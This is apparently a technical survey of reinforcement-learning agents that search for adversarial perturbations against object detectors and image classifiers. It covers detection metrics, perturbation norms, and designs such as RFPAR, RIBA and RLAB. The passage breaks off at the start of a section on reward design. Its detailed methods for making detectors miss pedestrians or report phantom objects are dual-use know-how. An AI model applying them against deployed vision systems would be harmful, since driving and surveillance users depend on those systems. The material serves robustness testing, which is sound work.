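# Reinforcement learning with shaped rewards for adversarial attacks on object detectors

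## Object detectors, adversarial perturbations and reinforcement learning

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class (such as "car" or "person") and a confidence score. Automated driving, video surveillance and medical imaging use such models. Small changes to the input image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a detector miss an object, give it the wrong class or report an object that is not there. An adversarial attack is a search for such a change, and researchers run attacks on benchmark images to measure how robust a detector is.

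The best-known attacks use the detector's own gradients to compute how to change the image, so the attacker needs the model's weights. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, does not require them. The agent changes the image, submits it to the detector and receives a reward that depends on the output. If only a finished attack earns reward, the agent has no guidance until it succeeds. A shaped reward also gives credit for progress, such as a drop in the detector's confidence. This guides the agent but may steer it towards changes that never lead to a successful attack.

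### From an image to a list of boxes

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of detectors that, in dense mode, produce 8,400 candidate boxes for every image of 640 by 640 pixels, whatever the image shows. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard benchmark dataset, that makes 84 numbers per candidate and about 705,000 per image. In a street photograph, most candidates cover road, wall or sky and have low scores. Some detectors add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN use one network to propose regions and a second to classify them.

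Two filters then reduce the number of candidates, in the order described in *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking the second filter. The first filter, the confidence threshold, discards every box that scores below a chosen value. *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025), which trains an agent to attack detectors, counts an object as detected above 0.5, while *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 0.25. An attack that lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.4 therefore leaves the pedestrian undetected at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.25.

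The second filter removes duplicates. Several candidates usually fit the same object, and the detector has to recognise that they do. It measures their overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose box A, around a pedestrian, is 100 pixels wide and 200 high and has a score of 0.90. Box B is the same size, lies 10 pixels to the right of A and has a score of 0.80. The two boxes share 90 × 200 = 18,000 pixels and together cover 22,000, so their IoU is 0.82. A third box of the same size, C, lies 80 pixels to the right of A, around a second pedestrian. A and C share 4,000 of the 36,000 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.11.

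Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box in a class and discards every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit. It then repeats this with the remaining boxes. With a limit of 0.5, NMS keeps A and C and discards B, so the output shows two pedestrians.

Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS. Some newer detectors do not. YOLO26's default mode returns at most 300 detections, because its training assigns a single prediction to each object, and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, has 300 fixed prediction slots. YOLO26 can also run in a dense mode with NMS, so a tester cannot determine from the model's name alone which post-processing the attacked model used.

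### Mean average precision

Detector accuracy is usually measured by mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, an evaluator matches the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by people. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU with a drawn box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Each drawn box can match only one detection. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the next step, in which the evaluator starts with the most confident detection, adds the others in descending order of confidence, and computes precision and recall each time.

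Say a test set contains three people, and the detector returns three "person" boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The evaluator smooths the curve by giving each level of recall the highest precision at that level or above. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of 1/3, 2/3 from there to a recall of 2/3, and 0 beyond, because the detector never found the third person. The area under this curve is the average precision (AP) for the class, which is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56. If the set also contains one car, which the detector found without false alarms, the AP for cars is 1 and the mAP is the mean of the two, 0.78.

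If an attack makes the detector miss the person with a score of 0.70, the AP for people falls to 1/3 and the mAP to 0.67. If an attack only lowers the first score from 0.95 to 0.75, the detector still finds every object it found before, but the false alarm now ranks first, so the AP for people falls to 4/9 and the mAP to 0.72. A fall in mAP therefore doesn't prove that any object disappeared. Testers can measure disappearances with the removal rate, the share of originally detected objects that are no longer detected after the attack, which Song and colleagues report alongside mAP.

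mAP also depends on the IoU threshold. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), the two common versions are mAP@50, which uses the single threshold 0.5, and mAP@50:95, which averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A box with an IoU of 0.62 is correct at only three of the ten, so an attack that only shifts boxes can greatly reduce mAP@50:95 without changing mAP@50. A smaller difference is how many recall levels are used to sample the precision-recall curve. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the classical procedure for Pascal VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, uses 11 levels, while COCO's uses 101. Two mAP figures are comparable only if they were computed using the same procedure.

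### Perturbations and their limits

A perturbation is the change δ that an attacker makes to an image x, so the detector receives x + δ. Its pattern matters more than its strength. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) used a faint perturbation to cut the mAP of one Faster R-CNN model from 69.1% to 5.9%. When they randomly shuffled the same perturbation before adding it, the model still scored 68.7%.

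Without some limit the task would be trivial, since an attacker could paint the image black. Three measures of size, called norms, are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however much each of them changed. (Some papers count colour values instead, three to a pixel.)
- L2 is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it reflects the total amount of change.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255, a common choice, lets every colour value of every pixel move by at most eight of its 255 steps, as Gu and colleagues explain.

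The norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders, so a claim that one attack needs a "smaller" perturbation than another means little unless the norm is known. On a 640 by 640 colour image, a perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255 has an L∞ norm of 0.03, an L2 norm of about 35 and an L0 norm of 409,600, counted in pixels. Turning 100 black pixels white gives an L∞ norm of 1, the maximum, but an L2 norm of about 17 and an L0 norm of 100. Song and colleagues use the second kind of perturbation. Their agent sets the colour values of a few chosen pixels to the maximum or to zero.

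### What the attacker knows and wants

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker submits images and sees either the outputs with their confidence scores (score-based) or only the final labels or boxes (decision-based). Each submission is a query. Queries are the main cost of a black-box attack because providers of models behind web interfaces typically charge for each one, as Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. A long run of queries can also expose the attacker.

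Papers use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. Many add a "grey-box" category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies EBAD, an attack that prepares its perturbations on a set of known substitute models, as black-box. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists it under both headings. Checking exactly which outputs the attacker received is safer than relying on the label.

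Attacks on detectors also differ in their goals. A vanishing attack removes objects from the output, usually by lowering their scores below the threshold. A mislabeling attack leaves the box in place and changes its class. A fabrication attack raises the scores of candidates that cover nothing, so that phantom objects appear. Some attacks aim to cause any error, while others aim to slow the system. In one driving scene, Gu and colleagues raised the number of detections from 7 to 40, which left the detector as fast as before but slowed the program that tracks objects from frame to frame.

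### Why a detector is harder to attack than a classifier

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier's single prediction for an image is wrong, but an object detector makes many predictions per image, and an attack may have to change all of them.

A detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes for a single object, hundreds or thousands according to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019). Suppose an attack on the street photograph lowers the score of box A from 0.90 to 0.10, so the confidence threshold removes it. NMS had discarded box B because of A, so B, with its score of 0.80, now takes A's place in the output. The detector still finds the pedestrian, in a box 10 pixels further to the right. To erase the pedestrian, the attack has to push every overlapping candidate below the threshold at the same time.

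Xie and colleagues found that an attack on a two-stage detector could fail if it targeted only the regions proposed for the clean image, because the perturbed image produced new regions that the second network still classified correctly. They therefore attacked about 3,000 proposals per image, instead of the about 300 the detector would normally keep, so that any new region would lie close to one already under attack. Attacking every possible box is infeasible because the number of boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels.

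Detectors without NMS have no discarded duplicates that could replace the winning box, so the argument that Wu and colleagues made in 2019 applies to them less directly. They are not necessarily easy to attack, however, because all their prediction slots depend on the same image, and a perturbation that lowers the score in one slot may raise it in another.

Success is harder to define for attacks on detectors. Winter and colleagues observe that an attack on a classifier either works or does not, whereas an attack on a detector can remove an object, change its class or move its box, and can do so for some objects and not for others. One of the attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' survey counts as successful only if every box in the image disappears, so removing nine objects out of ten counts as a failure. Such partial success is common on detectors, and a shaped reward can give credit for it.

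### Reinforcement learning with the attacker as agent

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function. In an attack on a detector, the state might be the current image, perhaps together with the detector's latest output. An action might be a change to the image, such as giving one chosen pixel a new colour, and the next state would be the changed image. The reward would be a number that the attacker's program computes from the detector's response.

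An episode is one run of the agent on an image, from the clean image to success or a step limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. Discounting therefore favours short attacks, which also use fewer queries.

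The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. It is normally a neural network that outputs probabilities, from which the agent draws its action. In Song and colleagues' attack, a convolutional network takes the image as input and outputs the means and standard deviations of normal distributions, and the agent draws pixel positions and brightness values from these distributions. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the expected return.

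A policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust them. Take an episode with a single step, and write π(a) for the probability of action a and R(a) for its reward. The expected reward is J = Σ π(a)R(a). The reward of a given action does not depend on the policy's parameters, so only π(a) changes when they change, and the gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) R(a) = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a).

The last expression is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the agent can estimate it by trying actions. After each trial, it raises the log-probability of the action it took, in proportion to the reward. Song and colleagues use this algorithm, which is called REINFORCE.

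The detector enters this formula only through the number R(a). The formula therefore doesn't need a gradient through the detector, which would show how R(a) changes when a pixel changes slightly. The same update applies even if the detector is a remote service or contains steps with no usable gradient.

Suppose an agent can alter either the left or the right part of an image, and at first chooses each with probability 0.5. Altering the left part lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.90 to 0.60, for a reward of 0.30. Altering the right part doesn't change the confidence, so the reward is 0. Let the probability of choosing the left be π(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with θ starting at 0. The derivative of log π(left) with respect to θ is then 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, one trial on the left increases θ by 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, which raises π(left) to 0.54. A trial on the right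 leaves θ unchanged. After many trials, the agent nearly always chooses the left.

Krone and colleagues use a different method for the same goal in RIBA, their attack on image classifiers. A second small network, the critic, learns from past trials to predict the reward of a perturbation, and the policy follows the critic's gradient. The policy can update 120 times against the critic between two queries to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, RIBA fooled a standard classifier on all 9,498 test images that the classifier had labelled correctly, with a median of 50 queries per image. This shows that a policy can learn from a model's outputs alone, though the model in this case gives only one answer per image.

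The learning step in both RIBA and the attack by Song and colleagues treats an episode as one action followed by one reward, so the return equals the reward and the discount factor has no effect. A paper with "reinforcement learning" in its title may therefore use an agent that does not plan a sequence of changes.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward rewards the agent only when the attack succeeds, for instance with 1 when the detector stops detecting the last object and 0 at every other step. Until the agent first succeeds by chance, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so the agent cannot learn which attempts came closer to succeeding.

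A shaped reward also gives the agent credit for measured progress, such as a fall in the detector's confidence in the objects it still detects. This lets the agent learn before its first success, but it can also reward changes that never lead to one.

In the two-part example, the pedestrian's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, which is still above a threshold of 0.5. A sparse reward would therefore be 0 on both sides, so θ would not change and the agent would keep choosing at random.

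Song and colleagues' reward is shaped in this sense. It adds the total fall in confidence over all detected objects to the number of objects removed. If the confidences of three objects go from 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55, they have fallen by 0.65 in total and one object has dropped below 0.5, so the reward is 1.65. A sparse reward for clearing the whole image would still be 0. The shaped reward needs score-based access. Under decision-based access, the agent can't observe falls in confidence, so progress has to be measured more coarsely, such as by the number of boxes left. Adding a reward for progress can also change which policy is best, but potential-based shaping avoids this problem under certain conditions.

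In this literature, "sparse" can describe the perturbation as well as the reward. A "sparse attack" or "sparse perturbation" alters few pixels, and Song and colleagues describe the L0 norm as a measure of sparsity. "Few-pixel perturbation" is clearer. Song and colleagues' attack combines such a perturbation with a shaped reward, so a search for "sparse" and "reinforcement learning" can return work that uses shaped rather than sparse rewards.

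### Attacks by agents and attacks on agents

The same search also returns papers from a separate field, in which the reinforcement learning agent is the victim. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacker alters what a trained agent observes at each step of a task, so that the agent acts badly and collects less reward. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) deals with attacks on a group of trained agents. The two fields share nearly the same vocabulary, including the L∞ limit on the perturbation, but in this one "reward" usually means the victim's reward, which the attack reduces. In an attack on an object detector, the agent produces the perturbation, the reward is the attacker's own, and the victim is a vision model that need not have any connection with reinforcement learning.

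## Designing the attacking agent: what it sees, what it changes and how it learns

The designer of an attacking agent chooses what the agent observes, which changes it can make, how many steps an episode lasts and when training takes place. These choices depend on each other. For example, an agent needs almost no state if it makes one change to one image, but it needs to observe the attack's progress if it builds up a perturbation over hundreds of steps. Most of the designs below attack image classifiers, so a tester has to adapt them to detectors, which output a list of boxes.

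### What the agent observes

The simplest state is the image alone. RFPAR, the few-pixel attack by Song and colleagues, uses this state, and the detector's response reaches the agent only through the reward. The agent's input therefore stays the same size regardless of how many boxes the detector returns.

If the agent also sees the model's outputs, it can tell how close the attack is to success. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent the current image, the true label and the classifier's output probabilities, so the agent can act differently when the true class has a probability of 0.95 than when it has fallen to 0.40. This requires score-based access throughout the attack. With a detector, it also requires a fixed-length summary of the outputs, such as the current confidence of each object that the detector found in the clean image.

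A third option is to give the agent measurements instead of pixels. RLAB, the attack in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023), divides the image into small square patches and measures how much the probability of the correct class changes when it adds noise to each patch or removes it. The agent sees the patches ranked by this sensitivity, along with the class probabilities and the size of the perturbation over the last four steps.

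Such a state is easy to learn from but takes a lot of computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, and testing each patch separately requires that many modified images. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 178 queries per attack on a ResNet-50 classifier, too few to include one query per patch. The paper describes the sensitivity analysis as a single parallel operation on a graphics processor. A tester who pays for each image submitted to a remote model would have to count each modified image as a query.

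The state can also cover only part of the image. In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) adapted RFPAR to semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. They argue that an agent that sees the whole image soon concentrates its queries on a few large or easily disturbed regions and neglects the rest. Their agent instead receives a separate crop for each class in the model's prediction. With the same reward, it reduced a DeepLabV3 model's accuracy faster than the whole-image agent did for most classes. Accuracy on traffic signs, traffic lights and people fell sharply within about 200 queries. For object detection, the predicted boxes could define similar crops.

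### What the agent can change

The most general action is a perturbation of the whole image. In *AutoAttacker* (2019), an early attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen had the agent output 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image. The same design would need about 1.2 million numbers for a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. In RIBA, Krone and colleagues instead compute the perturbation at 32 by 32 pixels and scale it up to the size of the image. The agent chooses 3,072 numbers whatever the resolution, but it can't control fine detail.

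Domico and colleagues reduce the action much further. At each step their agent picks five colour values in the image and changes each by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ten numbers describe the action, five for the positions and five for the changes. The agent can still choose five of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image in about 2.3 quadrillion ways, but a poor choice wastes only one step. They chose five values and the 0.05 limit after preliminary tests with one to ten values per step and three limits on the size of a change.

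An agent can also place patches. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) describes each patch with five numbers: two for its position in the image, one for the texture chosen from a prepared collection, and two for the position within that texture from which to copy. The textures matter most when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Yang and colleagues found that single-colour patches performed poorly at this, and explain that such patches only remove information from the image. With textures, the attack fooled ImageNet classifiers in more than 99% of cases. The patches covered about 3% of the image when any wrong class would do, and about 10% on average when the attacker wanted a particular one.

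RLAB has the smallest set of actions. Because the state already ranks the patches, the agent only decides how many to change. In the 2023 version, it picks a number N from 1 to 8, and the program adds noise to the N + 1 most promising patches and removes it from N others. Eight actions are easy to explore, but because the agent depends entirely on the ranking, it cannot discover that two patches work well together if neither has much effect alone.

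RFPAR's agent chooses which pixels to change by drawing coordinates from normal distributions, which suit a rectangular area. But objects have irregular outlines, so a rectangle around one also contains background and parts of other objects, and changing those pixels makes the reward less informative. SegPAR's agent instead outputs a probability for every pixel in the crop, and the program sets this to zero for pixels outside the class being attacked.

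The designs also limit different norms. RFPAR keeps L0 small, RIBA limits L∞, and Domico and colleagues limit L2, so their results are not directly comparable, even on the same model and images.

### Episode length and training schedule

In a one-step episode, it is clear which action earned the reward, but the agent has to find the whole perturbation at once. With many steps, the agent can make small changes and adjust each one to the effect of the last. But an early change may affect the reward only much later, so the learning algorithm has to divide the credit among the steps. RFPAR falls between the two because its episodes have one step, but later rounds start from the best image found so far. Researchers disagree about whether the order of the changes matters enough to justify many steps.

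The training schedule determines whether learning carries over from one image to the next. A per-image attack trains a new agent on each image and discards it afterwards. It needs no training set, but every query made during training counts towards that image's query total. Krone and colleagues chose this schedule because black-box attacks usually aim to perturb each image independently, with as few queries as possible.

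A pretrained attack policy carries what it has learned over to the next image. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argued in 2019 that most attacks waste the information from their queries when they move on to another image, and Domico and colleagues make the same argument. Pretraining requires a state so that the policy can tell images apart. It also requires a second set of images to test whether the policy works on new ones. The query counts for a finished policy leave out the queries used in training.

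### A pretrained policy with many steps

Domico and colleagues trained agents against three classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. An episode of their main attack, RL Max Loss, runs as follows:

1. The program draws a random clean image and queries the classifier once to obtain the starting probabilities.
2. The agent observes the image, the label and the probabilities, and proposes changes to five colour values.
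3. The program applies the changes to a copy of the image. If the total perturbation then exceeds the limit, an L2 norm of 0.3, the program shrinks it to fit.
4. The program queries the classifier with the copy. If the probability of the true class has fallen, the copy becomes the current image. Otherwise the program discards it.
5. The agent receives a reward based on the fall in probability, or 0 if the program discarded the copy. The episode ends when the classifier gives a wrong answer or the agent reaches the step limit.

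Suppose the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.80. A first proposal lowers it to 0.72, so the program keeps the change. A second proposal raises it to 0.75, so the program returns to the image that scored 0.72. Each proposal uses one query, whether or not the program keeps it.

Keeping only changes that improve the attack prevents a bad action from undoing earlier progress, but it has two side effects. The attack cannot pass through a worse image to reach a better one. Also, a rejected proposal leaves the state unchanged, so a policy that always chose its most probable action would repeat that proposal until the episode ended. The policy therefore has to keep sampling its actions, even after training.

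Seven steps that each change five new colour values by the full 0.05 produce an L2 norm of 0.296, and an eighth would exceed the perturbation limit of 0.3. But successful attacks on new images took between 255 and 344 queries on average, so most queries must have gone into rejected proposals, smaller changes or rearrangements within the limit.

#### From REINFORCE to PPO

REINFORCE, the algorithm behind RFPAR, improves the agent's choices on average, but a single update can make them worse. Suppose that altering the left part of an image earns a reward of 0.30 and altering the right part earns 0.20. Both rewards are positive, so a trial on the right makes the agent more likely to choose the right again, even though the left earns more.

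Subtracting a baseline from the reward solves this. With a baseline of 0.25, the left earns +0.05 and the right −0.05, and a trial on either side moves the policy towards the left. The expected gradient stays the same for any baseline b that does not depend on the action, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

Yang and colleagues subtract such a baseline in PatchAttack. *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DBAR, an attack that works without confidence scores and uses a second network to predict the baseline for each image. The reward minus this prediction, called the advantage, measures how much better an action turned out than expected.

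In an episode with many steps, the advantage has to include later rewards. Let V(s) be the return that the second network predicts from state s. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and Domico and colleagues estimate the advantage as a weighted sum of this error and all later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

They set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95, so a change is credited with about 54% of an unexpected gain that comes ten steps later. An early change that makes a later success possible therefore receives part of the credit.

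REINFORCE has a second weakness, which is that it uses each trial for one update only. Its gradient formula averages over actions drawn from the current policy, and after an update the old trials come from a policy that no longer exists. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Domico and colleagues use, reuses a batch of trials for several updates but limits how far the policy can move. For each action it computes the ratio between the new and old probabilities, ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), and maximizes the average of

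min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1) A),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1 with the nearer limit.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.20. If its advantage is positive, PPO raises the probability, but once it reaches 0.22 the ratio is 1.1 and a further increase no longer improves the objective. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.18 no longer improves the objective. These limits keep a few lucky trials from changing the whole policy at once. Domico and colleagues start by letting the ratio vary by 0.1 on either side of 1 and shrink this range to zero over training.

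#### What training added

Domico and colleagues trained each agent for 1,200 policy updates with three random seeds. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the success rate of RL Max Loss rose by 13.2% against VGG-16, 9.3% against ResNet-50 and 8.7% against ViT-B/16. The average number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% on SVHN.

After training, the attack on VGG-16 succeeded on 64% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 59% of those from SVHN. The paper does not specify whether the 13.2% gain in success is relative or in percentage points, but either way the attack already succeeded on about half of the images at the start of training. Random proposals combined with the rule that keeps improvements were therefore already a workable attack, and learning made it moderately better. The fall in queries also needs careful interpretation, because the average covers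 only successful attacks, and the set of images on which the attack succeeds changes during training.

The policies worked on new images. Domico and colleagues had set aside half of each dataset's test images, and the success rate of RL Max Loss on these differed from its rate on the training images by at most four percentage points. However, the classifier was the same in both cases. The researchers suggest that adapting a trained policy to a new classifier could take less effort than training from scratch, but they did not test this.

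A second version of the attack, RL Min Norm, penalizes distortion in its reward instead of setting a fixed limit on the perturbation. Training helped this version less. It raised success by 5.1% to 9.7% and reduced the number of queries only against VGG-16. Domico and colleagues attribute the difference to RL Max Loss enforcing its limit in the program, while the agent in RL Min Norm has to learn from the reward to keep distortion low. This is a reason for testers to build any hard limit, such as a maximum number of changed pixels, into the environment.

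### A one-step agent trained on a single image

RIBA's design is nearly the opposite. It trains a one-step agent from scratch on each image, and the agent has no state because the image never changes. On CIFAR-10, the policy is a set of 3,072 means and 3,072 standard deviations, one pair for each colour value, rather than a neural network.

The attack begins with five random perturbations, which it submits to the classifier to obtain their rewards. It then repeats a cycle:

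1. The policy draws a perturbation δ = μ + σξ, where μ and σ are its means and standard deviations and ξ is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
2. The program squeezes each value into the permitted range, 8/255 in either direction on CIFAR-10, adds the result to the image and queries the classifier.
3. If the classifier gives a wrong answer, the attack ends. Otherwise the program stores the perturbation and its reward in a list called the replay buffer.
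4. The critic, a network with a single hidden layer of six units, trains on samples from the buffer. It receives 40 updates, each of which reduces the squared difference between its prediction Q(δ) and the recorded reward r.
5. The policy receives its 120 updates against the critic.

The algorithm is a simplified form of soft actor-critic, in which the policy is the actor. It differs from REINFORCE mainly in the fifth step. REINFORCE learns from a single number per trial, which doesn't show which of the 3,072 values earned the reward. The critic is a small network whose weights the attacker knows, so the attacker can compute how the critic's prediction changes with each value of δ. Because δ = μ + σξ, this gradient passes directly to the means and standard deviations. RIBA has no access to the classifier's gradient, so it builds a rough substitute from past queries that is valid only for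 one image. If the critic is wrong, the policy moves in a wrong direction until new queries correct the critic.

The replay buffer lets the agent make these updates without new queries, because each stored pair of perturbation and reward remains valid when the policy changes. PPO can reuse its trials only briefly, since their usefulness depends on the policy that produced them. More updates per query reduce the number of queries needed, but only up to a point. In tests on 200 images, raising the number of policy updates from 20 to 120 lowered the average number of queries from 120 to 107, while 160 updates gave an average of 108.

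The policy also needs a reason to keep exploring. Its training minimizes the average of

α log π(δ) − Q(δ).

The first term penalizes a policy that concentrates its probability on a few perturbations. Training adjusts the weight α to keep the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, near a target. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, here −3,072. Krone and colleagues set it to −3, and their attack needed 107 queries on average, compared with 306 at the usual value. The higher target makes the agent search more widely. If all colour values have the same spread, −3 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.24 before the squeezing step, and −3,072 to only 0.09.

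#### Results against Square Attack

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack, which adds coloured squares at random positions and does not learn. Both could make up to 10,000 queries per image, and the query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Classifier and dataset | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
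| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

RIBA is clearly better on CIFAR-10, but Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on that dataset and classifier. The ImageNet results are mixed. On Inception-v3, a convolutional network, Square Attack needed less than half as many queries as RIBA for a typical image. Krone and colleagues attribute this to Square Attack's starting pattern, which its inventors designed for convolutional networks. On the hardest 5% of images, RIBA needed fewer queries, with a median of 1,484 against Square Attack's 2,442.

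On the transformer ViT-B/16, RIBA had the lower median query count but the higher average. A minority of images must have needed a very large number of queries, so its advantage on hard images does not extend to this model. The median matters to a tester with a fixed query limit per image, while the average matters to one concerned with the total number of queries across a test set.

RIBA also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist perturbations. It succeeded on 18 of 100 images, as many as PGD, a standard white-box attack.

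One-step episodes also let RIBA submit several perturbations at once, because none depends on the result of the previous one. With batches of eight, it needed 24 calls to the classifier instead of 107, though the total number of images submitted rose to about 190. Domico and colleagues' agent cannot batch its proposals within an episode, because each one starts from the outcome of the last.

### Taking back earlier changes

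Domico and colleagues reject a harmful change at once, whereas RLAB's agent can remove noise that it added many steps earlier and that no longer contributes much. Sarkar and colleagues compare this with board games, in which a program searches many moves ahead because it cannot take a move back. An agent that can undo its moves has less need to foresee their consequences. Undoing moves takes less computation than looking ahead, but it is not equivalent, because the agent corrects mistakes only after making them.

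Because the agent has only a few actions to choose from, it can use a different learning algorithm, a dueling deep Q-network. The network estimates the return of each available action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. This would not work for a perturbation with thousands of continuous values. "Dueling" means that the network computes the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately and then adds them, which helps when most actions lead to similar results.

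Sarkar and colleagues trained the agent on 80% of the validation images and tested it on the rest. The 2025 version fooled ResNet-50 on every ImageNet test image, though the reservation above about query counts applies. Using patches of 32 by 32 pixels reduced the average number of queries from 178 to 114 but raised the average L2 norm from 2.48 to 63.45.

### Signs of a failing design

AutoAttacker is useful today mainly because Tsingenopoulos and colleagues reported its failures in detail. Their agent had 100 steps to make a classifier label each digit as a specific other digit. It succeeded on 6% of images with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and on 44% with a limit of 0.4. When any wrong label counted as a success, the rate at the larger limit was 73.4%.

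One cause was the large action space. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that standard control tasks for this kind of algorithm rarely have more than 20 action dimensions, while theirs had 784. When an action space is too large, random exploration rarely finds a change whose effect can be distinguished from noise, and training makes no visible difference. A tester can check for this by running the untrained policy in the same environment with the same number of queries. If the untrained policy does as well as the trained one, the agent has learned nothing useful, even if the attack often succeeds. Later designs address this by changing fewer values per step, working at a lower resolution or restricting the agent to one region at a time.

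A flat return curve is a second warning, though an ambiguous one. If the return is flat and close to zero, the agent has found nothing to learn from. SegPAR gives an example from Cityscapes, a dataset of large street images. Song, Go and colleagues introduced a stricter reward, given only when the total number of mislabelled pixels grows. An agent that observed the whole image did worse with it than with the old reward, lowering DeepLabV3's mean IoU, a measure of accuracy, to 0.210 instead of 0.176. They attribute this to rewards becoming so rare in large images that the search stalled. With the same strict reward and one crop per class, the agent reached 0.101.

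If the return is flat but high, the agent has probably found all it can from its current starting point. PatchAttack stops training an agent when its reward no longer changes, while RFPAR resets the agent and continues from the best image so far. Estimated returns can also grow without limit. This sometimes happened in AutoAttacker, whose critic learned partly from its own predictions of future reward, when the discount factor was high and large perturbations were penalised. A constant reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 10 when γ is 0.9 but 100 when γ is 0.99, so errors can build up far more at the higher value. RIBA avoids this problem because its critic only predicts a reward that the program has already measured.

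The third sign is a policy that repeats one pattern. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that if the agent's first actions are similar, the critic trains on little variation and predicts nearly the same value for all of them. Its gradient then carries almost no information, so the actor keeps producing similar actions and the buffer fills with them. More random noise at the start, or an entropy term like RIBA's, counteracts this.

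An agent can also repeat the same choices across images, which is harder to notice because the attack may still succeed. Song and colleagues observed that agents without a memory of the best result for each image tend to settle on weaknesses that all the images share. A tester can detect this by running the policy on varied images and comparing the positions and colours it chooses. If they hardly differ, its choices barely depend on the input, and applying one fixed perturbation to every image would probably work about as well as the agent.

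## Writing the reward

An agent learns whatever raises its return, even if a higher return does not mean a better attack. The designer therefore has to check which outcomes receive the highest reward under the formula.

### Rewarding only success

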